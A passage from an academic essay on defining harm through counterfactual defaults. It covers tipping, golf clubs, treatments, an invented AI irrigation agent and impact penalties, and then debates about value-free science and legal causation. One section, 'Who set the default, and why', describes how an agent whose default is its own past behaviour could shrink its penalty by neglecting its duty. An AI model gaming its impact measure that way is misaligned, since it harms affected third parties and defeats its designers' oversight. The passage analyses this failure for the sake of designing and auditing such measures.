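max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

taking whichever alternative gives the largest value. Suppose that Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter, so d = 0.2. If she has only $5 and leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because she could not have left $20. If she has $30, any tip of at least $20 causes no harm, although $30 would be best for the waiter.

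### The golf clubs with and without a promise

Let A = 1 if Alice gives Bob the clubs and Y = 1 if he has them, so Y = A. Bob's utility is also Y. Alice keeps the clubs, so A = 0 and Y = 0. The two definitions then give these results:

| Situation | Default action | Harm compared with it | Default utility | Harm below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice promised nothing | Keep the clubs | max(0, 0 − 0) = 0 | 0 | max(0, min(0, 1) − 0) = 0 |
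| Alice promised the clubs | Give the clubs | max(0, 1 − 0) = 1 | 1 | max(0, min(1, 1) − 0) = 1 |

The promise affects the verdict only by giving us a reason to change the default. The equation and how much Bob enjoys golf stay the same.

The published versions of the second case appeal to different kinds of norm. In the version by Richens and colleagues, Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, so she has an obligation to him. In the version by Beckers and colleagues, Robin is Batman's long-serving caddy and has received new clubs at the start of every season, so the default seems to come from custom. Beckers and colleagues treat tipping similarly, so a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States but not in a European country where nobody expects one. If the default is stated only as a number or an action, readers cannot tell whether Bob had a right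 to the clubs or was only used to receiving them.

Beckers and colleagues also allow the default to depend on the context. An author could then publish a rule, such as "1 if Alice promised and 0 otherwise", instead of choosing a number after learning the facts. This would make it harder to adjust the default to suit a desired verdict.

### Where the definitions disagree

The two definitions give different results when the golf-clubs case includes a thief. Suppose Eve plans to rob Bob but would not dare to if he were holding a golf club. Alice has promised nothing and keeps her clubs, and Eve robs him. Let Bob's utility be 0 if Eve robs him, 1 if she leaves him alone and he has no clubs, and 2 if she leaves him alone and he has them. Eve surely harms Bob, so the default utility must be above 0, and 1 seems reasonable. But Alice's decision then also meets the first two conditions, because Bob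 ends up below 1 and would have had 2 with the clubs. The harm she causes is min(1, 2) − 0 = 1, the same as Eve's. If her default action is to keep the clubs, the harm she causes is 0.

Richens and colleagues use this case to argue against the default-utility definition. The problem seems to arise because a default level of welfare is set for Bob and so applies to everyone whose conduct affects him, whereas a designer can set one default action for Alice and another for Eve. Setting a default for each agent takes more work when there are many agents, but it records what each agent owed and to whom.

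Default actions also give odd results. Suppose a doctor follows clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm, because it compares the prescription with itself. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that a default action is a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that the right comparison here is with no treatment. This answers the objection, but the same prescription now has two harm scores, one for the drug's effects and one for the doctor's compliance. Anyone who publishes a score needs to state which of these it measures.

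The example of the two treatments shows how much the choice of default can affect the numbers. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 1 then harms the 16 per cent of patients who die after it but would have survived with treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms all 20 per cent who die after it, including those who would have died anyway, because the treatment itself kills them. By the same reasoning, giving no treatment harms 46 per cent, since half of untreated patients die and one treatment or the other would have cured 92 per cent of those.

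| Choice | Survival rate | Harm, default action "no treatment" | Harm, default utility "cured" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object that, with no treatment as the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and that this makes no treatment preferable to treatment 2. The first point is correct, but the second holds only for someone who minimises harm and ignores benefit, or who has a high λ. Under U − λh, no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so no treatment scores higher only if λ is above 3. Richens and colleagues object to the last column of the table because medicine usually measures a drug's harms against a placebo. If treatment 1 works less well than treatment 2 for some patients, people would normally call it less beneficial for them, not harmful.

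Neither definition easily handles a reimbursed theft. Alice steals money from Bob, and Eve responds by giving him the same amount. Bob ends up where he started, so he is not below any obvious default utility. He would also have been no better off without the theft, since Eve would then have given him nothing. Richens and colleagues count only the direct path from the theft to Bob's money, excluding Eve's response, and so correctly conclude that Alice harmed him. Beckers and colleagues object that a modeller who can choose the paths has an extra way to tailor the result. The choice of paths would at least need to be declared as another parameter.

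A designer may also have practical reasons to prefer one definition. The time needed to check for harm under the default-utility definition can grow exponentially with the number of variables, because the check requires searching through alternatives and sets of variables to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect real models of harm to be small enough for this to be practical. Richens and colleagues answer that it is impractical even for their dosing model, which has a continuous range of doses and outcomes.

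### How to justify a default

Neither group gives a general method for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues compare the default to the control condition in a trial. Whether a drug is effective also depends on what it is compared with, and statisticians leave that choice to whoever asks the question. Beckers and colleagues say that many factors can make a default reasonable and that people may disagree about it, for instance over whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life. They consider this flexibility a strength.

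The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds a more radical view. He thinks the only fundamental facts are comparisons, such as that one act leads to a better world than a second and a worse world than a third, so no act is harmful in itself. If he is right, it is a mistake to ask for the true default. *Some Acts Really Harm* describes his view and argues against it. If some acts really do harm, as the article claims, then a declared default can be wrong, not just unpopular.

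The choice of default can reverse which of two treatments counts as less harmful. In an example from *Quantifying Harm*, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures him completely (utility 1) or kills him (utility 0). Suppose the risk of death is 10 per cent. If the default is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so surgery is less harmful. If the default is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.05, so surgery is more harmful. Beckers and colleagues think 0.5 is reasonable for a patient who has got used to the medication. This is sensible for one patient making his own decision, but basing defaults on what people are used to could be unfair as a general rule, because people who have learned to expect polluted water would count as less harmed by it than people who expect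 clean water.

Beckers and colleagues also cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently in low-value and high-value contexts, although the possible payments and their probabilities were the same. A default utility that shifts with the context would explain this. Rigoli and colleagues instead explain it by a change in the utility function, and nobody has yet run an experiment to distinguish the two explanations. The results concern how people choose, so they cannot show which default a regulator should adopt.

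Policies that affect many people require further choices. Beckers and colleagues let an author specify groups that a policy must not burden disproportionately, decide how large a gap counts as disproportionate, and set a penalty for exceeding it. They also add a function that adjusts probabilities. In their example, a car has a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident at the speed limit and half that chance at 80 per cent of the limit, yet most people want a driverless car that drives at the limit. The measure matches this preference if the function treats such small risks as zero. But the measure would then also leave out some deaths that slower driving would prevent, which a public authority may not want.

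### The dispute over harm in medicine

Harm aversion has become controversial in personalised medicine. *The Application Matters* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, describes a common interpretation of "first, do no harm" in which killing a patient who would have lived outweighs saving one who would have died. This amounts to setting λ above zero. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023), Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud object that, when the outcome is death, such a policy will in general cause more deaths.

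For instance, suppose that only 15 per cent of patients in the earlier example are allergic to treatment 2, so its survival rate is 85 per cent and its expected harm is 0.075. With λ = 1 it scores 0.775, which is below treatment 1's 0.8. A harm-averse hospital therefore chooses treatment 1, and 50 more patients in every 1,000 die. Patients who don't know whether they are allergic, and who care only about surviving, would choose treatment 2. The weight λ thus represents the concerns of doctors or society, and may conflict with what the patients want.

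*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) argues that such preferences are coherent. It also argues that statisticians should not tell decision-makers which utility function to adopt, because that choice involves ethical judgements and legal requirements. On this view, the extra deaths are a consequence of a preference that someone has stated. That makes it even more important that whoever sets λ makes it public and reports the deaths along with the reduction in harm.

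Trial data also leave part of the causal layer undetermined. Even if a trial shows that 50 per cent of patients survive untreated and 80 per cent survive with treatment 2, it cannot show whether the patients whom the treatment kills would have recovered without it, since nobody can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated. By the default-action formula, the harm of treatment 2 is 0 if all the allergic patients would have died anyway and 0.2 if they would all have recovered. The figure of 0.1 assumes that the allergy is independent of natural recovery.

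Richens and colleagues use the same gap to argue that agents need causal models. Two environments can have identical outcome statistics but different amounts of harm, so a reward that depends only on actions and outcomes cannot distinguish them. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, any such reward will favour a needlessly harmful action in some environment, even if the agent retrains there. The proof does not show how to obtain the information that outcome data lack.

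*Counterfactual Harm* (2025), which argues against the counterfactual definition, uses an example about tuberculosis to show that comparing treatments in pairs can produce a cycle. A simple illustration has three treatments and three patients, with the number of years each patient would live:

| Patient | Treatment A | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
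| 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Choosing A over B benefits two patients and harms one. The same is true of choosing B over C and of choosing C over A, so no treatment is the least harmful in these comparisons. A single declared default avoids the cycle because each treatment then gets one score, measured against that default. The scores still depend on which default the author picks.

Recent papers extend these definitions to more complicated decisions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers sequences of decisions. It defines an action's harm rate as the share of individuals for whom an alternative that does worse on average would have been better. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) separates the harm that a treatment causes directly from the harm it causes through an intermediate variable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of an AI system's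 decision relative to a baseline decision, but calculates it using the system's internal model of the world. If that model is false, the calculated harm could be low even when the decision causes serious harm.

*Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026), on auditing models that predict how patients respond to treatment, makes the untestable assumption explicit. The auditor declares a "sensitivity budget", an upper limit on the share of patients whose response would differ between two courses of treatment, and calculates the range of possible harm within that limit. In the original example, treatment 2's benefit exceeds its harm by 0.3, whatever the link between allergy and natural recovery. If the auditor declares that at most 40 per cent of patients would fare differently with treatment 2 than with no treatment, the maximum possible harm falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The limit is a factual claim,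 not a norm, but no trial can confirm it, so readers need to know why the auditor chose it.

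## Checking a two-layer impact measure: a worked example

A small invented example shows how an outside auditor could examine an impact measure that keeps its norms separate from its causal model. An AI agent runs one household's irrigation system, and the pipes also reach a neighbour's flower bed. The equation is the same as in the earlier story of the dying flowers, except that the agent replaces the person who could have watered them.

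### The irrigation agent

Let H = 1 if the weather is hot, W = 1 if the agent waters the neighbour's flowers, and D = 1 if they die. Then

D = H × (1 − W).

It is hot, so H = 1. Dead flowers are a loss of 10, the agent loses 3 by watering, and the penalty has weight λ = 1. The agent has nothing else to gain or lose, so it chooses the action with the lower total of its own loss and the penalty.

The designer also has to declare a default action. If the agent has no duty to water, the default is W = 0, the flowers die, and the baseline loss is 10. If it has that duty, the default is W = 1 and the baseline loss is 0.

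The remaining choice is the deviation rule. Krakovna and colleagues describe an "absolute difference", which counts any change in value, and a "truncated difference", which counts only decreases. Either rule works with either default. If L is the actual loss and L₀ the loss under the default action, the two penalties are

any change counts: |L − L₀|
only added loss counts: max(0, L − L₀).

| Default | Deviation rule | Penalty for not watering | Penalty for watering | Total cost of not watering | Total cost of watering | Choice |
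|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Any change | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 | Refrain |
| No duty | Only added loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Refrain |
| Duty | Any change | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 | Water |
| Duty | Only added loss | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3 | Water |

The equation is the same in all four rows, but the agent waters the flowers only if it has a duty to. In the first row, it would be penalised for saving them, because they would have died by default. The second row matches the side-effects penalty in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind*. That penalty never applies to inaction and counts only changes for the worse, so by itself it gives the agent no reason to save the flowers.

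### Leaving the agent's action out of the model

Suppose the agent has never watered the neighbour's bed, and the designer leaves W out of the model. With W always 0, the equation reduces to D = H, which fits every hot and cool day on record. The designer has now built the fact that nobody waters the bed into the equation, just as Halpern and Hitchcock build dry wood and oxygen into theirs for the forest fire.

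Declaring a duty to water makes no difference here, because the measure compares the predicted state with the state under the default action, and this model predicts dead flowers in both. The penalty is therefore 0 whatever the agent does, so the agent doesn't water and avoids losing 3. If the designer instead declared living flowers as the baseline state, both actions would carry a penalty of 10, and the agent would still not water because of the 3 it would lose by watering.

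Someone who read only the normality layer would think this agent looks after the neighbour's flowers. An auditor should therefore start by comparing the model's variables with a list of everything the agent can do, here every valve it controls. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (Halpern, 2014) mentions an analysis of software errors in which the program's specification determined the variables. An auditor could use the irrigation system's documentation in the same way to find that W is missing, but not to find that the model leaves out something about the neighbour's garden.

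### Testing the equation

The original equation predicts that the flowers die only if it is hot and the agent does not water them. An auditor can test this by growing the same flowers in pots, heating half of them in a greenhouse and watering half of each group. The shortened equation, D = H, also passes a test in which nobody waters a heated pot, but it wrongly predicts that heated flowers die even when they are watered. The auditor therefore has to vary conditions that are missing from the model, starting with those the agent can change.

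The test may reverse the agent's choice without any change in the norms. Suppose that in such heat, watering saves the flowers only one time in five. The expected loss under the duty default is then 8, so not watering adds only 2. Since watering costs 3, the agent does not water, despite its duty. To object, the neighbour would need to question the greenhouse results or the cost of the water, since the designer already accepts the duty.

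A test in a greenhouse may not show how the agent will behave in a garden. Lindner and colleagues expect designers to test an impact measure in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the one where the agent will work. For an agent that trades financial assets, they suggest running it on historical data and then on deliberately extreme inputs. The designer of the irrigation agent could similarly run it on records of past summers and then on a simulated drought in which watering costs 15. The agent would stop watering even under a duty, because that cost exceeds 10. The designer may not have considered before this test whether the duty should lapse in a drought.

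### Varying the parameters

To see which parameters matter, we can replace the numbers with letters. Let c be the cost of watering and ℓ the loss if the flowers die. On a hot day, the agent waters under these conditions:

| Default | Deviation rule | The agent waters if | With λ = 1 and ℓ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Any change | c < −λℓ | c < −10 |
| No duty | Only added loss | c < 0 | c < 0 |
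| Duty | Either | c < λℓ | c < 10 |

At a cost of 3, only the default matters, so an auditor who changed only the deviation rule would conclude that the choice of rule makes no difference. But suppose the agent has to flush its pipes anyway, and emptying them over the flower bed costs it 1 less than using the drain, so c = −1. With no duty, the agent waters the flowers if only added loss counts, but uses the drain if any change counts, because saving the flowers would then bring a penalty of 10. Lindner and colleagues have a similar example, in which an impact penalty discourages an agent from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even though it could do so at no cost while doing its other tasks. An auditor therefore has to try the parameters in combination and in more than one situation.

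The weight λ has an equally uneven effect. Under a duty, the agent waters at a cost of 3 if λ is above 0.3, but with no duty it never does, however high λ is. In that case, a designer who raised λ after complaints about dead flowers, hoping to make the agent more careful, would achieve nothing. If any change counts, raising λ would even make the agent more reluctant to help.

The table also shows that an auditor can learn little by watching the agent. Only the product λℓ affects its choice, so it behaves the same way with λ = 1 and a loss of 10 as with λ = 2 and a loss of 5. An agent that never waters the flowers may have no duty to water them, or may have a duty and a λ of 0.2. This is a practical reason to require designers to write their parameters down.

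The two numbers in that product also need different justifications. The neighbour can probably say what her flowers are worth to her. Lindner and colleagues quote a suggestion by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli that λ loosely represents how far the designer thinks the specified reward may be wrong. On that interpretation, the auditor should ask the designer what evidence supports that estimate.

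### Adding variables

Suppose the neighbour has her own sprinkler, and let S = 1 if it is running. The equation becomes

D = H × (1 − W) × (1 − S).

If the sprinkler is off, nothing changes. If it is on, the flowers live whatever the agent does, so the penalty for not watering under a duty falls from 10 to 0, and the agent sensibly doesn't water, which saves the 3. The new variable corrects the old equation, which was wrong on any hot day when the sprinkler was running.

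Halpern calls a larger model a conservative extension if it adds variables without changing any relation among the original ones. Such an extension cannot change the penalty for killing the flowers, because the penalty depends only on whether they would die under each setting of W, and that is the same in both models.

Verdicts about actual causes are less stable, because the Halpern-Pearl test may also set the new variables to unusual values. Suppose a model includes a fence around a flower bed and living flowers, but neither affects the other. We then add a variable for deer. No deer are present, and the flowers would die only if there were deer and no fence. Everything in the old model remains true, since without deer the flowers live with or without a fence. But under the test without normality, the fence is now a cause of their survival, and the witness is a world with deer and no fence.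 Halpern uses a series of such additions to prove that verdicts can reverse endlessly.

To stop the reversals, Halpern assumes that no world in which a new variable departs from its equation is as normal as the actual world. The deer then make the witness too abnormal for the fence to count as a cause. Under this assumption, new variables can turn a single event from a cause into a non-cause, but never back. He admits that the assumption is strong, because it treats whatever the new variable actually did as normal. It would be hard to defend in a village full of deer. An auditor who adds variables to test a causal claim therefore has to examine the normality ordering too.

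An impact penalty can change if the new variable brings a loss of its own. Suppose the agent draws its water from a pond, and watering the flowers kills fish worth 8. Krakovna and colleagues' general formula compares each source of value separately and adds up the results, so we can treat the fish and the flowers as separate losses. With no duty, watering now carries a total loss of at least 3 + 8 = 11, and the agent refrains. Under a duty to water, the default action also kills the fish, so their deaths add nothing to the penalty. The agent waters, causing a real loss of 11 to prevent a loss of 10. The doctor who followed clinical guidelines got a harm score of zero for the same reason. Even an auditor who accepts the duty should therefore repeat the calculation with inaction as the default, to find out how much harm results from following the duty.

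### Who set the default, and why

The entry "duty to water" could come from an agreement between the two households, from a factory setting or from a record of what the agent usually does. An auditor needs to know which, because each source needs a different justification. The auditor should also check that the designer entered the default before the flowers died.

The agent's own record is a risky source. Jonathan Livengood put a similar problem to Halpern and Hitchcock. A homeowner asks a neighbour to water her flowers, but the neighbour is known to be unreliable and nobody expects her to do it. Is the neighbour then less of a cause when the flowers die, and if so, can people escape responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence? Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that she is no less morally culpable, but that people would still see her as less of a cause because they would hold the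 homeowner partly responsible for choosing her.

The agent could escape its penalty in an impact measure if the default depended on its own past behaviour. Suppose the default is that the agent waters with probability p, the share of past hot days on which it watered, and the measure penalises only loss beyond that default. The expected penalty for not watering is then 10p. Once p falls below 0.3, this penalty is smaller than the cost of watering, which is 3, so the agent stops watering. Each further hot day lowers p, and the penalty shrinks towards zero. If the default came from an agreement between the households instead, ignoring the agreement would not lower the penalty.

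### "Too much flexibility"

The main objection comes from Halpern and Hitchcock themselves, who worry in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* that a normality ordering gives the modeller "too much flexibility", since a suitable ordering can defeat any causal claim. A designer can similarly defeat an impact measure by declaring that the default action is whatever the agent did. The actual state and the baseline are then identical, so the penalty is 0 under both deviation rules, whether the flowers live or die.

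The equations limit this freedom. The normality clause adds a requirement to the test for causes, so it can remove causes that the equations allow but cannot create new ones. A designer can therefore use the default to excuse the agent for anything, but cannot use it to blame the agent for an effect it could not have had. In the irrigation example, changing the default can create a penalty, but the penalty for the flowers never exceeds their value of 10, and on a cool day it is always 0 because watering makes no difference.

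Halpern and Hitchcock reply that modellers have to defend their orderings, and that psychology, policy and law constrain what they can defend. For example, Kahneman and Tversky told people about a Mr Jones who has an accident, and who usually leaves work at 5:30 but occasionally leaves early to run errands. Whether he had left at his usual time affected which alternatives people considered when thinking about the causes. In law, a pedestrian crossing the street legally who jumps out of the way of a car and injures a bystander is not liable, because a reasonable person would have done the same. Halpern and Hitchcock do not expect such considerations always to single out one ordering, but think that these considerations offer "resources for a rational critique of models".

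This reply works well against the crudest abuse. No contract or statute supports the rule that an agent's default is whatever it happens to do, and the same rule would excuse every other agent too. The reply also works well if the household has agreed in writing to water the neighbour's flowers on hot days, because the auditor can read the agreement, set the default to W = 1 and calculate the penalty.

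The reply is weaker if there is no agreement. No statute is likely to mention the neighbour's flowers, and there is hardly a settled standard for what a reasonable irrigation agent would do. Auditors could argue by analogy, but their answer may depend on which analogy they choose. The agent seems to have a duty if it is like a person who sees the flowers wilting and could easily save them, but it has none if it is like a garden sprinkler.

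Psychology gives even less guidance on this question. People's views about what is normal for Mr Jones are good evidence of how they judge causes, but Halpern and Hitchcock leave open which factors ought to influence those judgements. An impact measure also affects what an agent will do. Even if a survey found that most people think it normal to ignore a neighbour's flowers, it would not follow that the agent should ignore them.

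Halpern and Hitchcock's *Graded Causation and Defaults* cites an argument by Hitchcock and Knobe that judgements of actual causation typically pick out good targets for corrective action. By that standard, the agent's inaction is an obvious target whatever anyone promised, since spending 3 on water would have saved flowers worth 10. But the household would pay the 3 and the neighbour would gain the 10, so calling the inaction a good target already assumes that the household should bear the cost.

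The reply also does not cover every parameter. A contract may state what the agent must do, but it is unlikely to specify λ or whether an unexpected benefit counts as a deviation. Nor does the reply address missing variables. When the designer left out W, even a signed agreement to water the flowers would not have changed the penalty. Halpern later warned that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that "can be abused".

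If more than one default remains defensible, the agent could calculate its choice under each and act without asking only when the choices match. This would adapt Lindner and colleagues' suggestion to treat a high penalty as a signal that the designer should give feedback. On a cool day, the irrigation agent would leave the neighbour's flowers alone under both defaults, so it wouldn't need to ask. On a hot day, the defaults would lead to different choices, so it would have to ask before the flowers die.

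## Whether stating the parameters settles disagreement or moves it

If the irrigation agent has to ask which default applies, somebody must first decide whom it should ask. The household owns the agent and pays for the water, but the flowers belong to the neighbour, and the two may well disagree. The designer can state either answer clearly as a parameter. A reader would then know which default was chosen, but might still wonder whether the person who chose it was entitled to do so.

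### Three meanings of "legitimate"

Declared parameters could make a measure more legitimate in at least three senses:

- Open to inspection: outsiders can read each parameter and work out how the result depends on it.
- Open to challenge: the people affected can object, and someone who is able to change the parameter has to answer them.
- Properly authorised: whoever set the parameter was entitled to set it.

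Suppose the agent's manufacturer prints "no duty to water a neighbour's plants" in its manual. The neighbour can then predict that her flowers will die in hot weather. But she is not a customer, so the manufacturer has little reason to answer her letters, and nobody appointed it to decide what households owe each other. Publishing the default only opens it to inspection, but that still helps the neighbour, since she could hardly object to a default she had never heard of.

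A parameter can also be set by a legitimate authority without being open to inspection. A jury is entitled to decide whether a driver was negligent, but it usually gives no reasons, so nobody can check which standard of care it applied.

Philosophers disagree about who should choose the values that shape expert advice. Smith (2026), in *Science Policy Advising & Political Legitimacy*, asks which values advisory committees may use, given that the committees affect the legitimacy of the policies they advise on. Smith also describes what the philosopher Soazig Le Bihan calls democratic values accounts, which hold that committees should use the values of the public or its representatives. *Managing Values in Science* objects that if scientists always followed the public's existing values, they would be less able to help the public revise them. For instance, if most people in a farming region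 did not care how many animals a harvesting robot killed, a measure that used their default would never report the deaths, and they would have less reason to reconsider. A two-layer measure can partly avoid this problem, because its author can also publish the results under defaults that few people hold.

None of these senses guarantees that people will accept a measure. Horizons' *Science, democracy, and the terms of engagement* (2026) reports research across European democracies in which citizens valued experts' independence and credentials but disapproved of their involvement in policy when it went against the citizens' own interests and values. On this account, better communication would not remove the conflict. Philosophers of science also disagree about whether disclosing their values earns experts more trust. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency*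 lists many who recommend disclosure and others who warn that it can reduce trust. A neighbour who learns that the designer deliberately gave her flowers no weight may, with good reason, trust the agent less.

### Betz's defence of separation

The democratic argument for two layers is that experts should answer for the equations, and the public or its delegates for the norms. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) uses this argument to support value-free science. Betz argues that elected institutions should set a society's goals, and that a handful of experts would partly set them if moral assumptions were hidden in the findings policymakers use. Betz also argues that people who rely on science in private decisions would lose some of their autonomy if its findings depended on a scientist's moral views.

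Betz's main opponents build on a 1953 argument by the philosopher Richard Rudner. In his view, evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. Heather Douglas applies this to dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. Regulators will shut down useful businesses if scientists wrongly conclude that dioxins cause cancer, and the public will be exposed to a dangerous substance if scientists wrongly conclude that they don't.

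Some invented numbers show how values enter. Let p be the probability that dioxins are dangerous at current levels. Suppose a needless ban costs 1 and a failure to ban a dangerous substance costs 4. A ban then has the lower expected cost if

1 × (1 − p) < 4 × p,

which means p > 0.2. If the two mistakes were equally costly, the threshold would be 0.5. When p is 0.3, a scientist who has to give a plain yes or no therefore cannot avoid taking a position on the costs.

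Betz denies that scientists have to give a plain yes or no. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had suggested in 1956 that they should assign probabilities and leave the decision to others. Betz adds that they can still give useful advice when they don't know the probabilities. They can run several models, vary the level of statistical significance, report a range of results, or say only that an outcome is possible given what they know. They can also put an assumption into an "if" clause, as in "if these norms hold, this policy is advisable", which doesn't assert the norms.

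A two-layer measure produces conditional statements. An auditor can report that leaving the flowers dry carries a penalty of 10 if the agent has a duty to water them, and no penalty if it does not. Both statements follow from the equation, the value of the flowers and the weight on the penalty. The household and the neighbour can accept both statements and still disagree about the duty. This seems to me the best argument for the design.

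Douglas replies that an estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain, and that a scientist who treats the remaining doubt as unimportant has made a moral judgement about the consequences of error. Betz answers that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, which policymakers already take for granted. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidance for authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge. When authors know the most, they can state a probability distribution. When they know less, they may be able to give only an order of magnitude, or say only whether a quantity will rise or fall. When they know very little, they can report that.

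This answer suits a written report better than an AI system, which has to act. Suppose tests show only that watering saves the flowers between 20 and 60 per cent of the time. Under a duty to water, the expected extra loss from not watering is between 2 and 6, while watering itself adds a loss of 3. That range does not settle whether the agent should water, so the designer must add a rule, such as assuming the worst case for the flowers. The rule is a normative choice and belongs in the normality layer, so hedging keeps the value judgement out of the equation but gives the designer one more parameter to defend.

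Betz acknowledges that he leaves some objections unanswered. One is that certain concepts mix description and evaluation too thoroughly to be separated, as "negligent" did in the model of Anne's spilt petrol. Another is that policymakers may ignore heavily qualified advice or make worse decisions when they receive it. Betz takes this second objection seriously, though he notes that the critics who raise it provide no detailed evidence.

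Even with a perfect separation, people could still argue about the norms. The researchers who wanted a value-agnostic impact measure hoped to avoid that argument, and Halpern and Hitchcock's worry about "too much flexibility" is partly a worry that the argument will never end. Still, people who know they are arguing about a duty can stop arguing about greenhouse results. Two people who would readily have agreed to water the flowers may also find that they can't agree on the principle behind it when a designer asks them to state one.

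### Winsberg and the choices nobody can list

The philosopher Eric Winsberg argues that values also enter through modelling choices that are too numerous and too deeply buried for anyone to declare. Parker's *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* sets out this argument. Climate scientists often estimate a forecast's uncertainty by comparing the results of several models, and those results depend on choices made over decades, such as which physical process to add next and how to represent it. The evidence often did not decisively favour one option, and Winsberg thinks social values then settled the choice. For instance, modellers prioritised predicting surface temperature and drought because these matter more to people than the average height of a particular pressure level in the atmosphere.

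Jeffrey might reply that a scientist can correct for such choices. For example, a doctor who knows that a medical test gives many false positives can allow for this when judging how likely a patient is to have the disease. Winsberg answers that nobody can do the same for a climate model, because the choices interact, different specialists made them at different times, and each specialist understands only part of the result. One American model he describes has more than a million lines of code. If he is right, the modellers could not publish a list of their value judgements even if they wanted to. This is a harder problem than the police form with no box for road design, since a critic who noticed that omission could ask for a new box.

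Parker thinks Winsberg exaggerates, because convenience can explain a choice that the evidence left open, without any appeal to social values. A research group may add one process before another because it already has the computer code or the right specialists, or because a leading group did the same. This is plausible, but it should do little to reassure a critic, since a model shaped by convenience may still underestimate flooding in some region. The people who live there would be no more likely to find the relevant choice in a published list than if social values had shaped it.

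Parker also objects that Winsberg concentrates on precise probabilities, which climate scientists do not know enough to justify. The IPCC instead uses broad categories, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent. If a different modelling choice moved an estimate from 75 to 80 per cent, the outcome would still be "likely". Hidden choices therefore affect coarse statements less often than precise ones.

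Winsberg agrees that coarse statements are the right strategy, but denies that they are value-free. The IPCC could have given a narrower range with less confidence or a wider one with more, and he thinks this choice depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Parker grants that something like Douglas's objection survives the move to coarser estimates, so the two positions are fairly close. Experts who use broad categories lose some precision, but they make one visible judgement that reduces the effect of many invisible ones. This is usually worthwhile for a designer who wants declared parameters.

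Parker also describes experts who publish estimates they don't fully stand behind. A large British study of future climate advised users that they could rely on its probability distributions between the 10 and 90 per cent levels, but acknowledged elsewhere leaving out some significant sources of uncertainty. Similarly, if a designer publishes λ = 1 only because the software requires a number, there is no reasoning behind the value for an auditor to examine.

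How far Winsberg's argument extends to AI depends on the causal layer. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* argues that scientists can achieve something like Jeffrey's ideal when their methods add little uncertainty of their own and nobody is likely to misunderstand or manipulate the results, but that climate science doesn't meet these conditions. The one-line equation for the flowers probably meets them, since anyone with a greenhouse can test it. A large neural network that an agent uses to predict the effects of its actions is more like a climate model. Its engineers chose training data, error measures and stopping points for many reasons, and could not easily say how each choice affected a particular prediction.

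Betz responds to this kind of difficulty by arguing that an ideal can be worth pursuing even if nobody fully achieves it. Scientists may lack the time or the ability to identify every uncertainty, but they can identify more than they do now. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, states the ideal in similarly modest terms, asking scientists to avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible". Winsberg could reply that an incomplete list of uncertainties misleads readers who take it to be complete. This seems right, but a designer can reduce the danger by stating which parts of the model nobody has examined.

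An auditor may also be able to detect the effect of a buried choice without finding the choice. Suppose two models of the flower bed are each wrong on 10 hot days out of 100. One wrongly predicts on all 10 that the flowers will survive without water, so the neighbour loses her flowers. The other wrongly predicts on all 10 that they will die, so the household wastes water. The auditor can count both kinds of error without knowing the engineers' motives. This works for flower beds because every summer brings new outcomes to check. It would help little with forecasts of the climate in 2100, which nobody can check before acting on them.

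Winsberg's argument does not imply that individual experts should start choosing values deliberately. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that a serious concern for the good of society counts against asking individual working scientists to weigh social consequences. Roussos (2024), in *Managing values in climate science*, wants scientists to be transparent about their values, but says that philosophers alone cannot determine which values are right.

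### Cause in fact and legal cause

Courts, climate economists and designers of fairness measures have all tried to separate facts from norms. None of them was measuring the impact of an AI system, so their experience applies to two-layer measures only by analogy.

Tort law has the oldest version of the division. A court first asks whether the defendant's conduct was a cause in fact of the injury, usually with the but-for test. It then asks about legal cause, also called proximate cause, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes as the grounds for limiting responsibility. This order resembles the one in Halpern and Hitchcock's theory, where the equations are used to identify candidate causes and the normality clause is used to remove some of them.

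As the philosopher Peter Lipton explains, Hart and Honoré claimed that even after cause in fact is established, the line between causes that carry responsibility and those that do not is often a matter of fact rather than policy. They thought this line rests on the distinction everyone already draws between causes and mere conditions. On their view, a judge applies this distinction when finding that Bob's malice made Anne's spilt petrol a mere condition of the fire.

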